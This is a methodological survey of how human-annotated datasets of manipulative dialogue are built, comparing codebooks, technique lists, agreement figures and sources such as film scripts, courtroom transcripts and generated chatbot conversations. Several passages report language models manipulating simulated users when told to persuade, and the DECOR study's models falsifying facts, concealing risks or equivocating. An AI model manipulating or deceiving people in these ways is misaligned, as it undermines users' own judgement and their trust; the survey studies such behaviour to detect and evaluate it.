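# Building a Human-Annotated Dataset of Manipulative Dialogue

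## What manipulative dialogue is and how one dataset of it was made

A dataset of manipulative dialogue is a collection of conversations that people, called annotators, have marked as manipulative or not. They usually also name the tactic used, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). Annotators follow a codebook of definitions, rules and examples. Researchers use their answers to derive a reference label for each dialogue, which they treat as correct when they train or test a computer model. Naming the tactics is a multi-label task, meaning that one dialogue may receive several labels, and annotators tend to agree less on the tactics than on whether a dialogue is manipulative.

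Datasets of manipulative dialogue are few and recent. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,000 dialogues between pairs of characters from film scripts. Seventeen college students labelled them, with three labelling each dialogue. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiManip, a set of 220 conversations among several people, taken from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*. Five undergraduates labelled each conversation. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. Seven paid annotators who had passed a screening test reviewed 553 of them.

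A fourth dataset, LegalCon, consists of courtroom dialogues labelled by the same four researchers who assembled it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study in which 1,035 people sought practical advice from language models, cites all four datasets as work on manipulation in dialogue. It also criticizes earlier research for relying on simulated or debate-style settings. That criticism is fair for these four datasets, since none of them records ordinary private conversation.

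### Influence that is neither argument, force nor a plain lie

The philosopher Robert Noggle begins *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Noggle lists ten such tactics and notes that many have everyday names, such as the guilt trip, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

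Noggle discusses a proposal by Sapir Handelman that places manipulation between rational persuasion, coercion and outright lying. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons to weigh. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so severe that nobody could reasonably expect the target to refuse. A liar tells the target something false. The distinction between manipulation and lying is the least secure of the three, because several philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation.

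Attempts to define what fills the space run into counterexamples. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits gaslighting well but nagging badly, since the target can hardly miss it. Other writers describe manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. That covers guilt trips but not nagging or peer pressure. Treating manipulation as pressure short of coercion covers those two, though most of the philosophers who describe manipulative pressure say only that *some* manipulation works this way. A definition could include both trickery and pressure, but it wouldn't explain why we use one word for them.

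Felicia Ackerman went further in 1995, arguing that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences resemble the clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. The record of failed definitions is some evidence that they are right. If they are, anyone writing a codebook for annotators has to choose where manipulation begins, because there is no existing boundary to describe.

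An invented exchange illustrates the choice. Dana tells her sister Ruth that she has accepted a job in another city. Ruth replies, "Mum asks every evening whether you're coming round." Dana promises to visit at weekends. "Of course, it's your life," says Ruth. "I just don't want you to find out afterwards what it did to her."

One reader will call this a guilt trip, because Ruth says her sister is free to choose but threatens her with future remorse. Another will think Ruth is telling Dana something she would want to know before signing a lease. To settle it, they would need to know whether the mother really asks every evening, and whether Ruth is worried about her or about being left to do the caring alone. The transcript doesn't show either. Noggle allows for this in his own list, where he remarks that making Tonya feel guilty about her plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously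 immoral.

### Why no outside fact settles the label

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to label a shadow on a scan as a tumour, but no comparable test can show whether Ruth is manipulating Dana. Ruth could be asked what she intended, but a manipulator has reason to lie, and on at least one account she need not have intended anything underhand. That account is Michael Klenk's, which treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness about the other person's reasons. Dana's account can't be relied on either, because successful gaslighting works by distorting the target's judgement.

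ChatbotManip comes closest to having an independent check on its labels, because Contro and colleagues knew what they had told each chatbot to do. They told some to use a named manipulation tactic, some only to be persuasive, and some to be helpful. Annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the first group's conversations, 75% of the second's and 10% of the third's. Contro and colleagues conclude that chatbots told to persuade often manipulate without being told to. That is a more natural conclusion than that the annotators mislabeled three-quarters of the second group, which would follow if the instructions were taken as the correct labels. The annotators were judging the text itself, not how it was produced.

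Readers also differ over details when they agree on the main point. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,021 texts about social influence on teenagers, a wider category than manipulation, and sought a judgement on each from a teenager, a parent, a psychologist, a communication expert and a teacher. In one text, a mother objects to her son Kuba's ripped jeans, holds up a well-dressed classmate as a model and warns that nobody will take Kuba seriously later. A teenage annotator and a communication expert both found the influence clearly visible. The teenager named four techniques and the expert three, with two in common. The teenager picked out fear, and judged the likely consequences significant where the expert judged them moderate. The expert added "Everyone knows it" and explained in a comment that Kuba used this technique when he said that everyone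 wears such jeans. The two therefore differed even about whose influence they were labelling, though it is hard to say that either misread the scene.

A reference label in this field therefore depends on the annotators, the codebook and the rule for combining answers. Wang and colleagues call the judgement "very subjective" and expected only moderate agreement for that reason. Without an outside check on the labels, agreement between annotators is a partial substitute. It can show that several people apply a codebook in the same way, but they may all be making the same mistake.

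### What researchers do with the labels

The first use is to train detectors, programs that flag manipulative conversations automatically. Wang and colleagues want to protect potential victims of abuse, and Contro and colleagues want to monitor chatbots. *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, trained a small language model on MentalManip. The model scored 0.674 on MentalManip's test dialogues in macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in both classes and has a maximum of 1. The score was the same with only 500 training dialogues, although a second measure, of how well the model ranks dialogues, fell slightly, from 0.807 to 0.792. More labels of the same kind therefore improved the model very little. The scores don't show whether the small model or disputable labels limited performance.

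Researchers also use labelled dialogues to test whether language models are manipulative themselves. For *CogManip* (2026), researchers had 13 language models play the assistant opposite the same simulated user, which produced 13,000 conversations of four turns each. They scored every conversation automatically, from 0 to 10, on 15 manipulation strategies. People labelled 300 of the conversations, 60 from each of five kinds of scenario, and two annotators worked independently on each conversation.

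This division of labour creates a third use, which is to check the automatic grader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, which the researchers worked out with university professors. This grader matched the human labels on one sample with an accuracy of 0.948, but an updated version matched another group of human answers, on a separate challenge set, with an accuracy of only 0.573. The researchers noted that the grader agreed more closely with experts, and suggested that it had captured a more stable, if conservative, reading of the cues. They may be right, but the two tests used different material as well as different people. The two figures show that a grader's reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing whose labels it had to match.

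### How LegalCon came about

*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called LegalCon and a detection system, also called CLAIM, that uses several cooperating language-model components to analyse courtroom talk. The four authors, all at Manipal University Jaipur in India, trained and tested the system on LegalCon. They chose courtrooms because manipulation there can affect a verdict and because earlier datasets had not covered legal language.

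Their transcripts are in English and come from American courts and television. A large share are Supreme Court transcripts from Oyez, a public archive. Others come from *Paternity Court*, *Support Court with Judge Vonda B.* and *The People's Court*. The authors acknowledge that these shows are staged, but defend using them because judges and legal professionals appear in them and the talk resembles real proceedings. They also report checking the transcripts against standard courtroom protocol. They do not say how many dialogues came from each source. They favoured long exchanges, mostly of around 1,000 words, and replaced the speakers' names with five roles: plaintiff, defendant, a lawyer for each, and judge.

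The finished dataset has 1,063 dialogues, 663 of them manipulative and 400 not, so that about 62% carry the positive label (our calculation). Annotators answered three questions. Is the dialogue manipulative? If it is, who is the primary manipulator? And which techniques does that person use? The third question is the multi-label one. Its eleven options came out of a review of courtroom dialogues and of earlier writing on psychological manipulation, after which the authors consulted psychology professors to verify and refine the list:

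- gaslighting
- guilt-tripping
- persuasion
- evasion
- framing the narrative
- dismissal
- character attack
- deflection
- minimization
- emotional appeal
- playing the victim

An appendix defines each technique in a sentence or two but has no entry for manipulation itself. The closest it comes is a clause in the definition of evasion, where manipulation "involves influencing or controlling someone or something unfairly to one's advantage". It defines persuasion as influencing people through reasoning or by appealing to their interests, which is close to what philosophers contrast with manipulation. It defines framing the narrative as highlighting some parts of a story to influence an audience. Most competent lawyers do both, so these definitions, taken literally, would count ordinary legal advocacy as manipulation. The authors labelled 400 dialogues as free of manipulation, so they must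 have applied some further standard that they did not write down.

Before turning to human annotators, Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried language-processing tools and large language models and found their performance "inadequate". They publish no figures for this trial. The closest they come to an example is an exchange about a child's birthday party that cost $2,000. ChatGPT-4o detected manipulation but named the plaintiff as the manipulator and guilt-tripping as the technique, both of which they count as wrong. One failure on one dialogue is very weak evidence about a model's general ability, especially when the right answer is itself a judgement.

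The four authors then labelled the dataset by hand, "leveraging evidences and inferences from LLMs and prior research". If annotators see a model's suggestion before deciding, it can influence their decisions, and two annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because of it. The authors do not describe what they looked at, for which dialogues, or at what stage. LegalCon's labels are human labels in the sense that a person made each final decision, but how much the LLMs influenced those decisions is unknown.

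The authors then checked the reliability of the labels by having the annotators independently label a subset of 100 dialogues, a little over 9% of the final total (our calculation). They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as chance level. Kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the primary manipulator was. For the techniques, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two annotators, and obtained 0.41. They describe this as moderate agreement, in line with expectations for subjective tasks in law and psychology.

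The figures fall as the questions become more specific, and the last two rest on less evidence than the first because annotators answered the second and third questions only for dialogues they had marked as manipulative. If manipulation was as common in the subset as in the whole dataset, that left about 62 dialogues (our calculation). The annotators had also written the scheme and already used it to label the dataset. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that four close collaborators understood the scheme in the same way, but weaker evidence that someone working only from the appendix would choose the same labels.

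In the last step, the authors "made an effort" to include only dialogues with majority consensus, because manipulation is subjective and, in their view, especially so in a legal setting. The phrase "made an effort" leaves room for exceptions. This filter also makes the dataset less representative by removing cases on which informed readers disagree, which may be a large share of the interesting cases in a courtroom.

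### What the LegalCon paper leaves unsaid

The paper doesn't give enough information to repeat the work or to decide how far to trust it. The version that Sheshanarayana and colleagues published in July 2025, in the proceedings of a workshop on social influence in conversations, contains the same account and figures.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, but LegalCon had four. Four people form six pairs, so 0.68 might be the average over all six or the result for one pair. The paper does not specify which. An average can also hide one annotator who disagrees with everyone else. The paper also does not state how many of the four labelled each dialogue outside the subset of 100, so a reader cannot tell how many annotators made up a majority.

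The reported alpha of 0.41 has a similar gap, because the authors do not name the distance they used, which is the rule for how far apart two answers are. Suppose one annotator marks evasion and deflection and another marks only evasion. They disagree completely under one rule and half agree under another, so the same annotations can yield different alphas.

They also omit the number of dialogues they dropped. The filter left 1,063, but without the starting total, readers can't tell whether it removed a handful of hard cases or a third of the collection. It is also unclear whether the 100 dialogues in the agreement check were drawn before or after filtering. If they were drawn after, the most disputed dialogues had already been removed, and all three figures would overstate the annotators' performance on courtroom dialogue in general.

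The failed trial of language models is the least documented part of the work. The authors do not name the models or report the instructions they gave them, and they set no standard for a model to meet. Their later experiments used two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with modest results. If the trial used models of that size, its outcome is weak evidence about larger models, and weaker still about the much stronger systems of late 2026.

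The last missing detail is how ties were handled. With four annotators, two may answer yes and two no, leaving no majority. Such dialogues may have been discarded, discussed until somebody changed their mind, or decided by one person. Discarding them makes the dataset easier, while discussion keeps the hard cases but gives them labels that half the annotators at first rejected.

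## Defining manipulation and its techniques for annotators

Sheshanarayana and colleagues applied their own scheme, but annotators who join a project from outside have only the codebook to go on. Its author has to decide whether manipulation requires an intention, how much text one label covers and which answers to allow, then write a list of techniques that outside annotators can tell apart. These choices partly determine which dialogues will count as manipulative before annotation begins.

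### Intention or effect

Many philosophers treat manipulation as intentional. Massimo Renzo, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting. Among writers who see manipulation as trickery, some hold that the manipulator must regard the feeling or belief she induces as unwarranted, while others ask whether it really is unwarranted. Suppose Ruth makes her sister Dana feel guilty about moving away, and sincerely thinks Dana ought to feel that way. Ruth isn't manipulating Dana on the first view, but she may be on the second if that much guilt is out of proportion. Annotators who apply the first view must guess what Ruth believes, and those who apply the second must decide how much guilt Dana deserves.

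Existing codebooks mix these standards. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". That phrase could refer to a motive or a result, but either way it excludes a father who frightens his daughter out of a bad investment purely for her sake. In LegalCon, guilt-tripping covers anyone who "tries to" make another person feel guilty, so a failed attempt counts, but gaslighting "makes someone doubt" their perceptions, so it apparently has to succeed. Gaslighting also has to succeed in ChatbotManip, but reciprocity pressure there means doing a small favour in order to create an obligation, and that purpose is hard to identify in a chatbot.

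The alternative is to ask about intention and effect separately. Szczęsny and colleagues did this in IMPACTeen, and agreement varied greatly between questions. Kappa was 0.914 for whether the target gave in, 0.414 for how clearly influence was present, 0.303 for how openly the influencer expressed an intention, and 0.143 for how serious the consequences might be. (The last three come from rating scales, for which the researchers used a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones.)

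The first figure is weak support for judging effects, because the researchers left out the 2,032 "hard to assess" answers to that question, about 45% of the total (our calculation). Possible consequences are also effects, and annotators agreed about them least. A better explanation is that people agree about what a text shows. Some of these texts showed a teenager giving in or refusing, but none could show how much harm would follow.

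*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) makes a similar separation for content moderation at the technology company Cisco. One label is for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and the other is for content, meaning harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the intent label is positive and the content label is negative. A manipulation codebook could likewise ask annotators whether a speaker attempts to manipulate the target and, separately, whether there is a visible effect on the target. Users of the dataset could then choose the label they need.

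### How much text one label covers

Wang and colleagues asked whether a dialogue "contains elements of mental manipulation", while LegalCon's annotators answered the question "Is the given dialogue manipulative?" The difference hardly matters for a film scene of six or seven lines. In a courtroom exchange of 1,000 words, however, a single manipulative remark is enough to answer yes to the first question but may not be enough for the second.

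MentalManip's annotators reported scenes in which characters manipulated each other, which made it hard to tell perpetrator from victim and affected which techniques the annotators chose. LegalCon records techniques only for the primary manipulator, so if a plaintiff and a defendant guilt-trip each other, it records only one side's guilt-tripping. ChatbotManip avoids this problem because its questions concern only the chatbot.

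Labeling smaller units locates the manipulation more exactly but misses tactics that depend on repetition. One request to visit isn't nagging, but the tenth may be. Berlin and Swanda judge whole conversations because a harmful direction can build up over messages that look harmless individually. *The Hidden Puppet Master* collected annotator ratings of both full conversations and individual turns. As a cheaper compromise, Wang and colleagues kept one label per dialogue and let annotators highlight the passages they considered manipulative.

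### Which answers to allow

ChatbotManip's annotators used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the chatbot was being manipulative, and rated each tactic the same way. To train detectors, Contro and colleagues converted the ratings to yes or no, counting an average of 4 or more as yes. They describe such an average as agreement, but 4 is the neutral midpoint if the scale ran from 1 to 7. Three neutral ratings would then produce a positive label, and so would ratings of 7, 3 and 2, even though two of the three annotators disagreed (our calculation).

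People also use numerical scales differently. In *CogManip*, some annotators' total scores ran from 0 to 120, and scoring habits differed even within the same group. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to a common average and spread before comparing them. A rescaled score shows only how a dialogue compares with the others that the same person read, not whether it is manipulative. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and chose the same number for 35.3% of them (six, by our calculation). Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.61, because the version for ordered scales gives partial credit when ratings are close. A scale suits the view that manipulation comes in degrees, but if the final label will be yes or no, it seems better to ask annotators for a yes or no than to derive one from averaged scores.

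An option such as "cannot decide" keeps guesses out of the data. Wang and colleagues offered it for techniques but not for the question of whether a dialogue was manipulative, where a forced guess does the most damage. IMPACTeen's annotators had the option when judging whether influence was present and used it in only 69 of 5,100 records, so a project can offer it without losing many labels. Heavy use of the option suggests that the text does not contain the answer. Confidence ratings seem less useful. Among MentalManip's 17 annotators, average confidence had no detectable relation to how often a person agreed with the others.

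Wang and colleagues also capped the number of techniques at three per dialogue. A cap discourages annotators from ticking everything, but it can create disagreement. Two annotators who notice the same five techniques must each drop two, and their lists may then have only one in common. ChatbotManip's annotators rated every tactic in turn, so they did not have to leave any out. That takes longer and may prompt annotators to see tactics they would not otherwise have noticed.

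### Three lists of techniques

MentalManip's list of techniques draws on *In Sheep's Clothing*, George Simon's book about manipulative people, and ChatbotManip's list draws on Noggle's encyclopedia entry. The table shows both lists alongside LegalCon's. We grouped the labels ourselves, and the grouping is approximate because several labels could go in more than one row.

| What the speaker does | LegalCon | MentalManip | ChatbotManip |
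|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a question or complaint | evasion, deflection, dismissal | evasion, denial | none |
| Makes conduct look less bad | minimization | rationalization, feigning innocence, playing the servant role | none |
| Induces guilt | guilt-tripping | accusation | guilt-tripping |
| Claims to be the injured party | playing the victim | playing the victim role | none |
| Attacks someone's worth or standing | character attack | shaming or belittlement | negging, peer pressure |
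| Threatens or frightens | none | intimidation, brandishing anger | emotional blackmail, fear enhancement |
| Undermines the target's judgement | gaslighting | none | gaslighting |
| Creates a debt | none | none | reciprocity pressure |
| Wins someone over | persuasion, emotional appeal, framing the narrative | persuasion or seduction | none |

No technique has the same name on all three lists. Several of MentalManip's techniques, such as denial and rationalization, are ways to escape blame for something already done. Six of ChatbotManip's seven definitions mention a request or compliance, so they describe pressure on a decision the target has not yet made. Contro and colleagues chose Noggle's tactics because ordinary people recognize "peer pressure" more easily than "brandishing anger". They did not claim the seven were complete, and they left out charm, exaggeration and nagging. They took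 reciprocity pressure from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which Irving does Tonya a small favour before asking for what he wants. Noggle's revised list of March 2026 omits that tactic, which is a reason for a codebook to record the version of any list it borrows.

Datasets can define the same technique differently. In LegalCon, gaslighting involves "denying the truth or altering reality". ChatbotManip requires only that the target doubts their own judgement and relies more on the manipulator's advice, which also describes a pharmacist who talks a customer out of a dangerous dose. The breadth of this definition may explain part of why ChatbotManip's annotators found gaslighting in as many as 56% of the conversations in which the chatbot was instructed only to persuade.

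LegalCon's labels overlap most where a speaker fails to answer. For example, a judge asks a landlord whether he returned a deposit, and he replies, "It was three hundred dollars. Ask her what she did to my carpet." He avoids the question, which is evasion, and turns attention to the tenant, which is deflection. Treating the sum as trivial is minimization, and ignoring her complaint is dismissal if his aim is to control what others know or decide. Annotators may understand the reply in the same way but choose different labels. This overlap is probably one reason they agree less on techniques than on manipulation itself.

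The landlord may also be innocent, since damage to the carpet could be his whole defence. LegalCon's definition of deflection has no exception for someone who correctly blames another person, and its definition of minimization has none for a loss that really was small. Its definition of playing the victim has the opposite problem, because it requires that the speaker "in reality" not be a victim, which may be what the court has to decide.

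MentalManip's definitions also cover innocent conduct. Its denial technique includes denying wrongdoing, which any wrongly accused person would do. Its persuasion or seduction technique includes "logical reasoning" that makes others lower their defences, and LegalCon's definition of persuasion also includes reasoning. Emotional appeals need care too, since Noggle notes that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

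In both datasets, annotators name techniques only after deciding that a dialogue is manipulative, so the definitions need only describe how the manipulator went about it, provided that annotators make the first decision independently of the list. But someone who has just studied eleven definitions is likely to look for examples of them, and will find reasoning or denial in almost any argument. A definition is safer if it states its own limits. Evasion, for example, could be defined as deliberately withholding relevant information from the other person by avoiding a question that the speaker ought to answer, with an exception for someone who openly declines and gives a reason.

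### One dialogue under all three lists

In another invented exchange, Mara asks her brother Leo when he will repay the £600 she lent him. "You're still thinking about that?" he says. "It's a few hundred quid." Mara tells him it was her rent money. "You never said it was your rent," Leo replies. "After the year I've had, I thought you'd be the one person who wouldn't hound me." Mara says he can pay her in the summer.

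Using LegalCon's list, an annotator could mark evasion because Leo never gives a date, minimization because he belittles the sum, and guilt-tripping and emotional appeal because of his last remark. The annotator couldn't tell from the transcript whether to mark gaslighting, which depends on whether Mara did tell him about the rent, or playing the victim, which depends on whether his year was as bad as he implies.

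Four techniques on MentalManip's list fit this dialogue: evasion, accusation (Leo implies that Mara is uncaring), rationalization and playing the victim role, whose definition in MentalManip does not require a false claim. The annotator therefore has to drop one. None of the definitions clearly covers belittling the debt or making Mara doubt her memory of what she said.

Only guilt-tripping clearly fits ChatbotManip's list, and only if Leo's evident wish to be left alone counts as a request. Gaslighting is doubtful because he offers no advice for Mara to rely on. The most obvious thing he does, which is to avoid naming a date, has no label. The same reader, interpreting the scene the same way, would therefore record four techniques, three or one, depending on the codebook. A detector trained on one of these datasets and tested on another is likely to make errors simply because the codebooks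 differ.

### Applying one rule or reporting an opinion

So far the aim has been to make annotators agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should first decide whether they want agreement. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and every annotator applies it, whatever they personally think. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own judgements, and the dataset works like a survey.

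Disagreement between annotators means different things in prescriptive and descriptive projects. Suppose three annotators call Ruth's remark to Dana manipulative and two do not. In a prescriptive project, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule fails to cover the case, and the codebook's author should find out which. In a descriptive project, the split may be a valid result, because people differ about such remarks, or someone may have misread the dialogue. Without a rule, it is hard to tell which. Röttger and colleagues therefore warn that agreement scores in descriptive work can at best show how subjective a task is, not how good the labels are.

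A descriptive dataset needs many annotators from the population whose opinions it is meant to represent. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected judgements from 641 people on only 15 examples. A prescriptive dataset needs fewer annotators but longer guidelines, and someone must choose whose view to write into them. Röttger and colleagues advise against leaving the choice between the two approaches open, because the result is neither a survey of opinion nor a set of labels that apply one rule consistently.

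The manipulation datasets come close to mixing prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Contro and colleagues admitted only annotators who could match each tactic to its definition, as a prescriptive project would, but they present the results as manipulation as the general population perceives it. Seven people are too few to support that description. Wang and colleagues accepted moderate agreement, which in a fully prescriptive project would have been a reason to revise their definitions.

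### Whether tighter definitions raise agreement

Röttger and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The groups differed only in their instructions. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was as follows.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
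|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but a short definition had no effect. This raises doubts about LegalCon and MentalManip, whose published definitions are a sentence or two per technique. Detailed guidelines might help less with manipulation, because annotators must judge it across a whole conversation and often without the relevant facts.

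Annotators can reach high agreement on the related task of labelling deception. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting deception by language models and uses human labels to test it. Two experts in the subject independently labelled the model's stated thoughts and its response in 600 scenarios, 120 from each of five domains, in which the model had a reason to deceive someone. Their protocol named three kinds of deception: falsification (inventing facts), concealment (leaving out important risks) and equivocation (using vague language to mask problems). Cohen's kappa was 0.870 for the thoughts and 0.836 for the responses.

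The scenarios often include the relevant facts, which gave the experts an advantage that annotators of ordinary conversation lack. In one, the model is told that it has won no national academic awards and is then asked for a plausible one to list, so a reader can compare the answer with the facts. Cai and colleagues also had no comparison group working without the protocol, so the scores don't show how much of the agreement came from it.

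Agreement was much lower in the education domain than in the others. Kappa for responses fell to 0.554, and the domain accounts for 26 of the 49 disagreements about responses (our calculation). Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of distinguishing strategic equivocation from teachers' simplification. Both leave things vague, but they differ in purpose. The protocol worked well where the text and the stated facts were enough, and less well where the experts had to infer an intention.

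Berlin and Swanda wrote much more detailed definitions. Each category of harmful content has a "constitution" that contains required elements, a decision procedure, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. A language model reads the whole document each time it labels a conversation. When models from different companies assign different labels, an AI system traces the difference to a passage in the constitution and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts or rejects.

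Berlin and Swanda first compared people with models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three people and three models labeled the conversations using the same constitutions, and the researchers counted how often each group of three disagreed on the label for intent.

| Category | Split labels per 1,000, people | Split labels per 1,000, models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
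| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were more consistent than people in every category, but for harassment the gap amounts to about two conversations (our calculation). A single rule may explain much of the large gap for nonviolent crime. That category's constitution covers piracy, but only one of four annotators applied it to a request to download a film for free, and Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases. The human trio disagreed on 118 conversations in this category (our calculation), so piracy could account for most of them. People also tended to file a conversation under one category and overlook others that applied, which would be just as harmful with a list of eleven manipulation techniques. Berlin and Swanda think more training would probably reduce some of the errors, but retraining people after every amendment would cost too much.

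The second experiment compared the constitutions with one-paragraph definitions, using six models and real ChatGPT conversations. The models disagreed less with the constitutions in every comparison that Berlin and Swanda report. The largest fall was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, for two models judging harassing intent. The smallest was from 2.5 to 1.7, for two models judging hateful content. The study is good evidence that detail makes models more consistent, but it doesn't show the same for people, because nobody tested people with the short definitions. It also didn't cover manipulation or test which parts of the constitutions helped.

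### How a narrow rule can miss the concept

That second experiment counts disagreements per 1,000 conversations, a measure that can fall simply because a rule flags fewer conversations. Suppose that under a broad rule two models each flag 40 conversations in 1,000, with 20 in common. They disagree on 40. Under a narrow rule, each flags two, with one in common, so they disagree on two. Disagreement has fallen 20-fold, yet still only half of the conversations flagged by each model are also flagged by the other (our calculation). Under the harassment constitution, readers should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and as few as 16 cases were positive.

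An early version of the harassment rule required a real, identifiable target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it missed 26 conversations that counted as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians and six conversations with unspecified targets, such as a request to bully "a child". All four human annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment, so models could have agreed perfectly when applying the rule and still have contradicted every annotator on those 23. Later amendments reduced the share of harassment that the rule missed from 65% to 48%.

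A codebook's author could easily make the same mistake with manipulation by calling a dialogue manipulative only if the transcript itself proves that something a speaker says is false. Annotators would agree almost every time, but they would miss Ruth's remark to Dana and nearly all nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The rule may still be useful if the label is "provable falsehood" rather than "manipulation". For a broader label, the author can collect dialogues that varied readers call manipulative before seeing any definition, then check how many fit the written rule.

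## Choosing the dialogues

Most conversation contains no manipulation. Wang and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues both describe manipulative language as relatively rare, but neither team reports a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the dialogues in a large collection are manipulative. A team that labelled 4,000 at random would find about 80, too few to divide among eleven techniques. To find 2,818, the number of manipulative dialogues in MentalManip, it would have to label about 141,000.

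Builders therefore enrich the pool, making manipulation more common in it than in ordinary talk. They can choose a setting where people have reasons to manipulate each other, filter a large collection for suspicious dialogues, or have a language model write new ones. With any of these methods, the share of manipulative dialogues in the dataset no longer indicates how common manipulation is in ordinary talk. Enrichment also affects kappa, which depends partly on how common each label is.

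### What each source distorts

LegalCon's transcripts combine very different kinds of talk. In a Supreme Court hearing, lawyers answer the justices' questions about law, and no witness testifies. On *The People's Court*, two people in a dispute accuse each other on television. Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't explain how they picked individual dialogues or say how many from each source are labeled manipulative. If most of the manipulative dialogues came from television and most of the others from the Supreme Court, a detector could score well by recognizing the source rather than the manipulation.

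Screenwriters often need an audience to grasp a character's motives within a few lines, so manipulation may be easier to spot in film dialogue than in everyday conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scripts may not reflect natural speech.

Khanna and colleagues preferred *Survivor* because its contestants speak in their own words and the competition rewards strategy. But contestants win by getting rivals voted out, so deception is part of a game they have all agreed to play. Producers also edit the footage for drama. One conversation that Khanna and colleagues label manipulative includes what is evidently the host's routine announcement about when to play an immunity idol, an object that protects its holder from the vote. A detector could learn to associate such announcements with manipulation.

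Generated conversations give researchers the most control. Contro and colleagues could balance tactics, topics and models in ChatbotManip because they specified all three. But a single model wrote both sides of each conversation, and its instructions included the chatbot's goal even when it was writing the user's lines. In one example, the requested tactic is negging, which means making someone feel inadequate so that they comply. The chatbot hints that the user's meetings reflect badly on their leadership. The user's reply, "I do want to be seen as an effective leader", helps the chatbot, whereas a real customer might have ended the conversation.

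Even "real-world" dialogues may be partly synthetic. *MENTALMAC* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes ReaMent, a dataset of 5,000 dialogues derived from web videos, as "real-world". The researchers took their material from an existing collection, and GPT-3 or models trained on GPT-3's output had generated all the parts they used.

### How Wang and colleagues found 4,000 film dialogues

The starting point for MentalManip was a public corpus of 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. Wang and colleagues searched it in two ways.

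The simpler search looked for stock phrases such as "know your place" and "you are too sensitive". The phrases came from self-help websites found by searching Google for terms such as "phrases manipulative people use", and were then reduced to 175. A dialogue matched if one of its sentences contained enough of a phrase's words: all of them for phrases of up to four words, 90% for five or six, 80% for seven to ten, and 70% for longer ones. Since a sentence can't contain a fraction of a word, only phrases of seven or more words could match with a word missing (our calculation). This search produced 1,406 dialogues.

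A phrase list is good at finding manipulative speakers who use stock phrases. It also picks out innocent speakers, because it includes the ordinary phrase "I do not remember". In the invented exchange about moving away, Ruth's remarks to her sister Dana match none of the 14 phrases printed in the paper.

For the other search, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each dialogue in the corpus contained mental manipulation. They read 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 (34%) manipulative. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on all 1,378 dialogues and their own labels, so that it could separate manipulation from general toxicity. They ran this classifier on the dialogues GPT-4 Turbo had flagged, and it selected 3,739 of them.

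The two searches together produced 5,145 hits. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and broken dialogues, sent the remaining 4,876 to annotators, and kept 4,000 after a quality review. By majority vote, the annotators had judged about 70% of these manipulative.

The rise from 34% to 70% has several possible explanations. The BERT classifier may have removed many false alarms, or the phrase search may have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo. The student annotators may also have applied a looser standard than the researchers. Separate figures for the two searches would help to choose between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give them.

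### What a filter keeps from annotators

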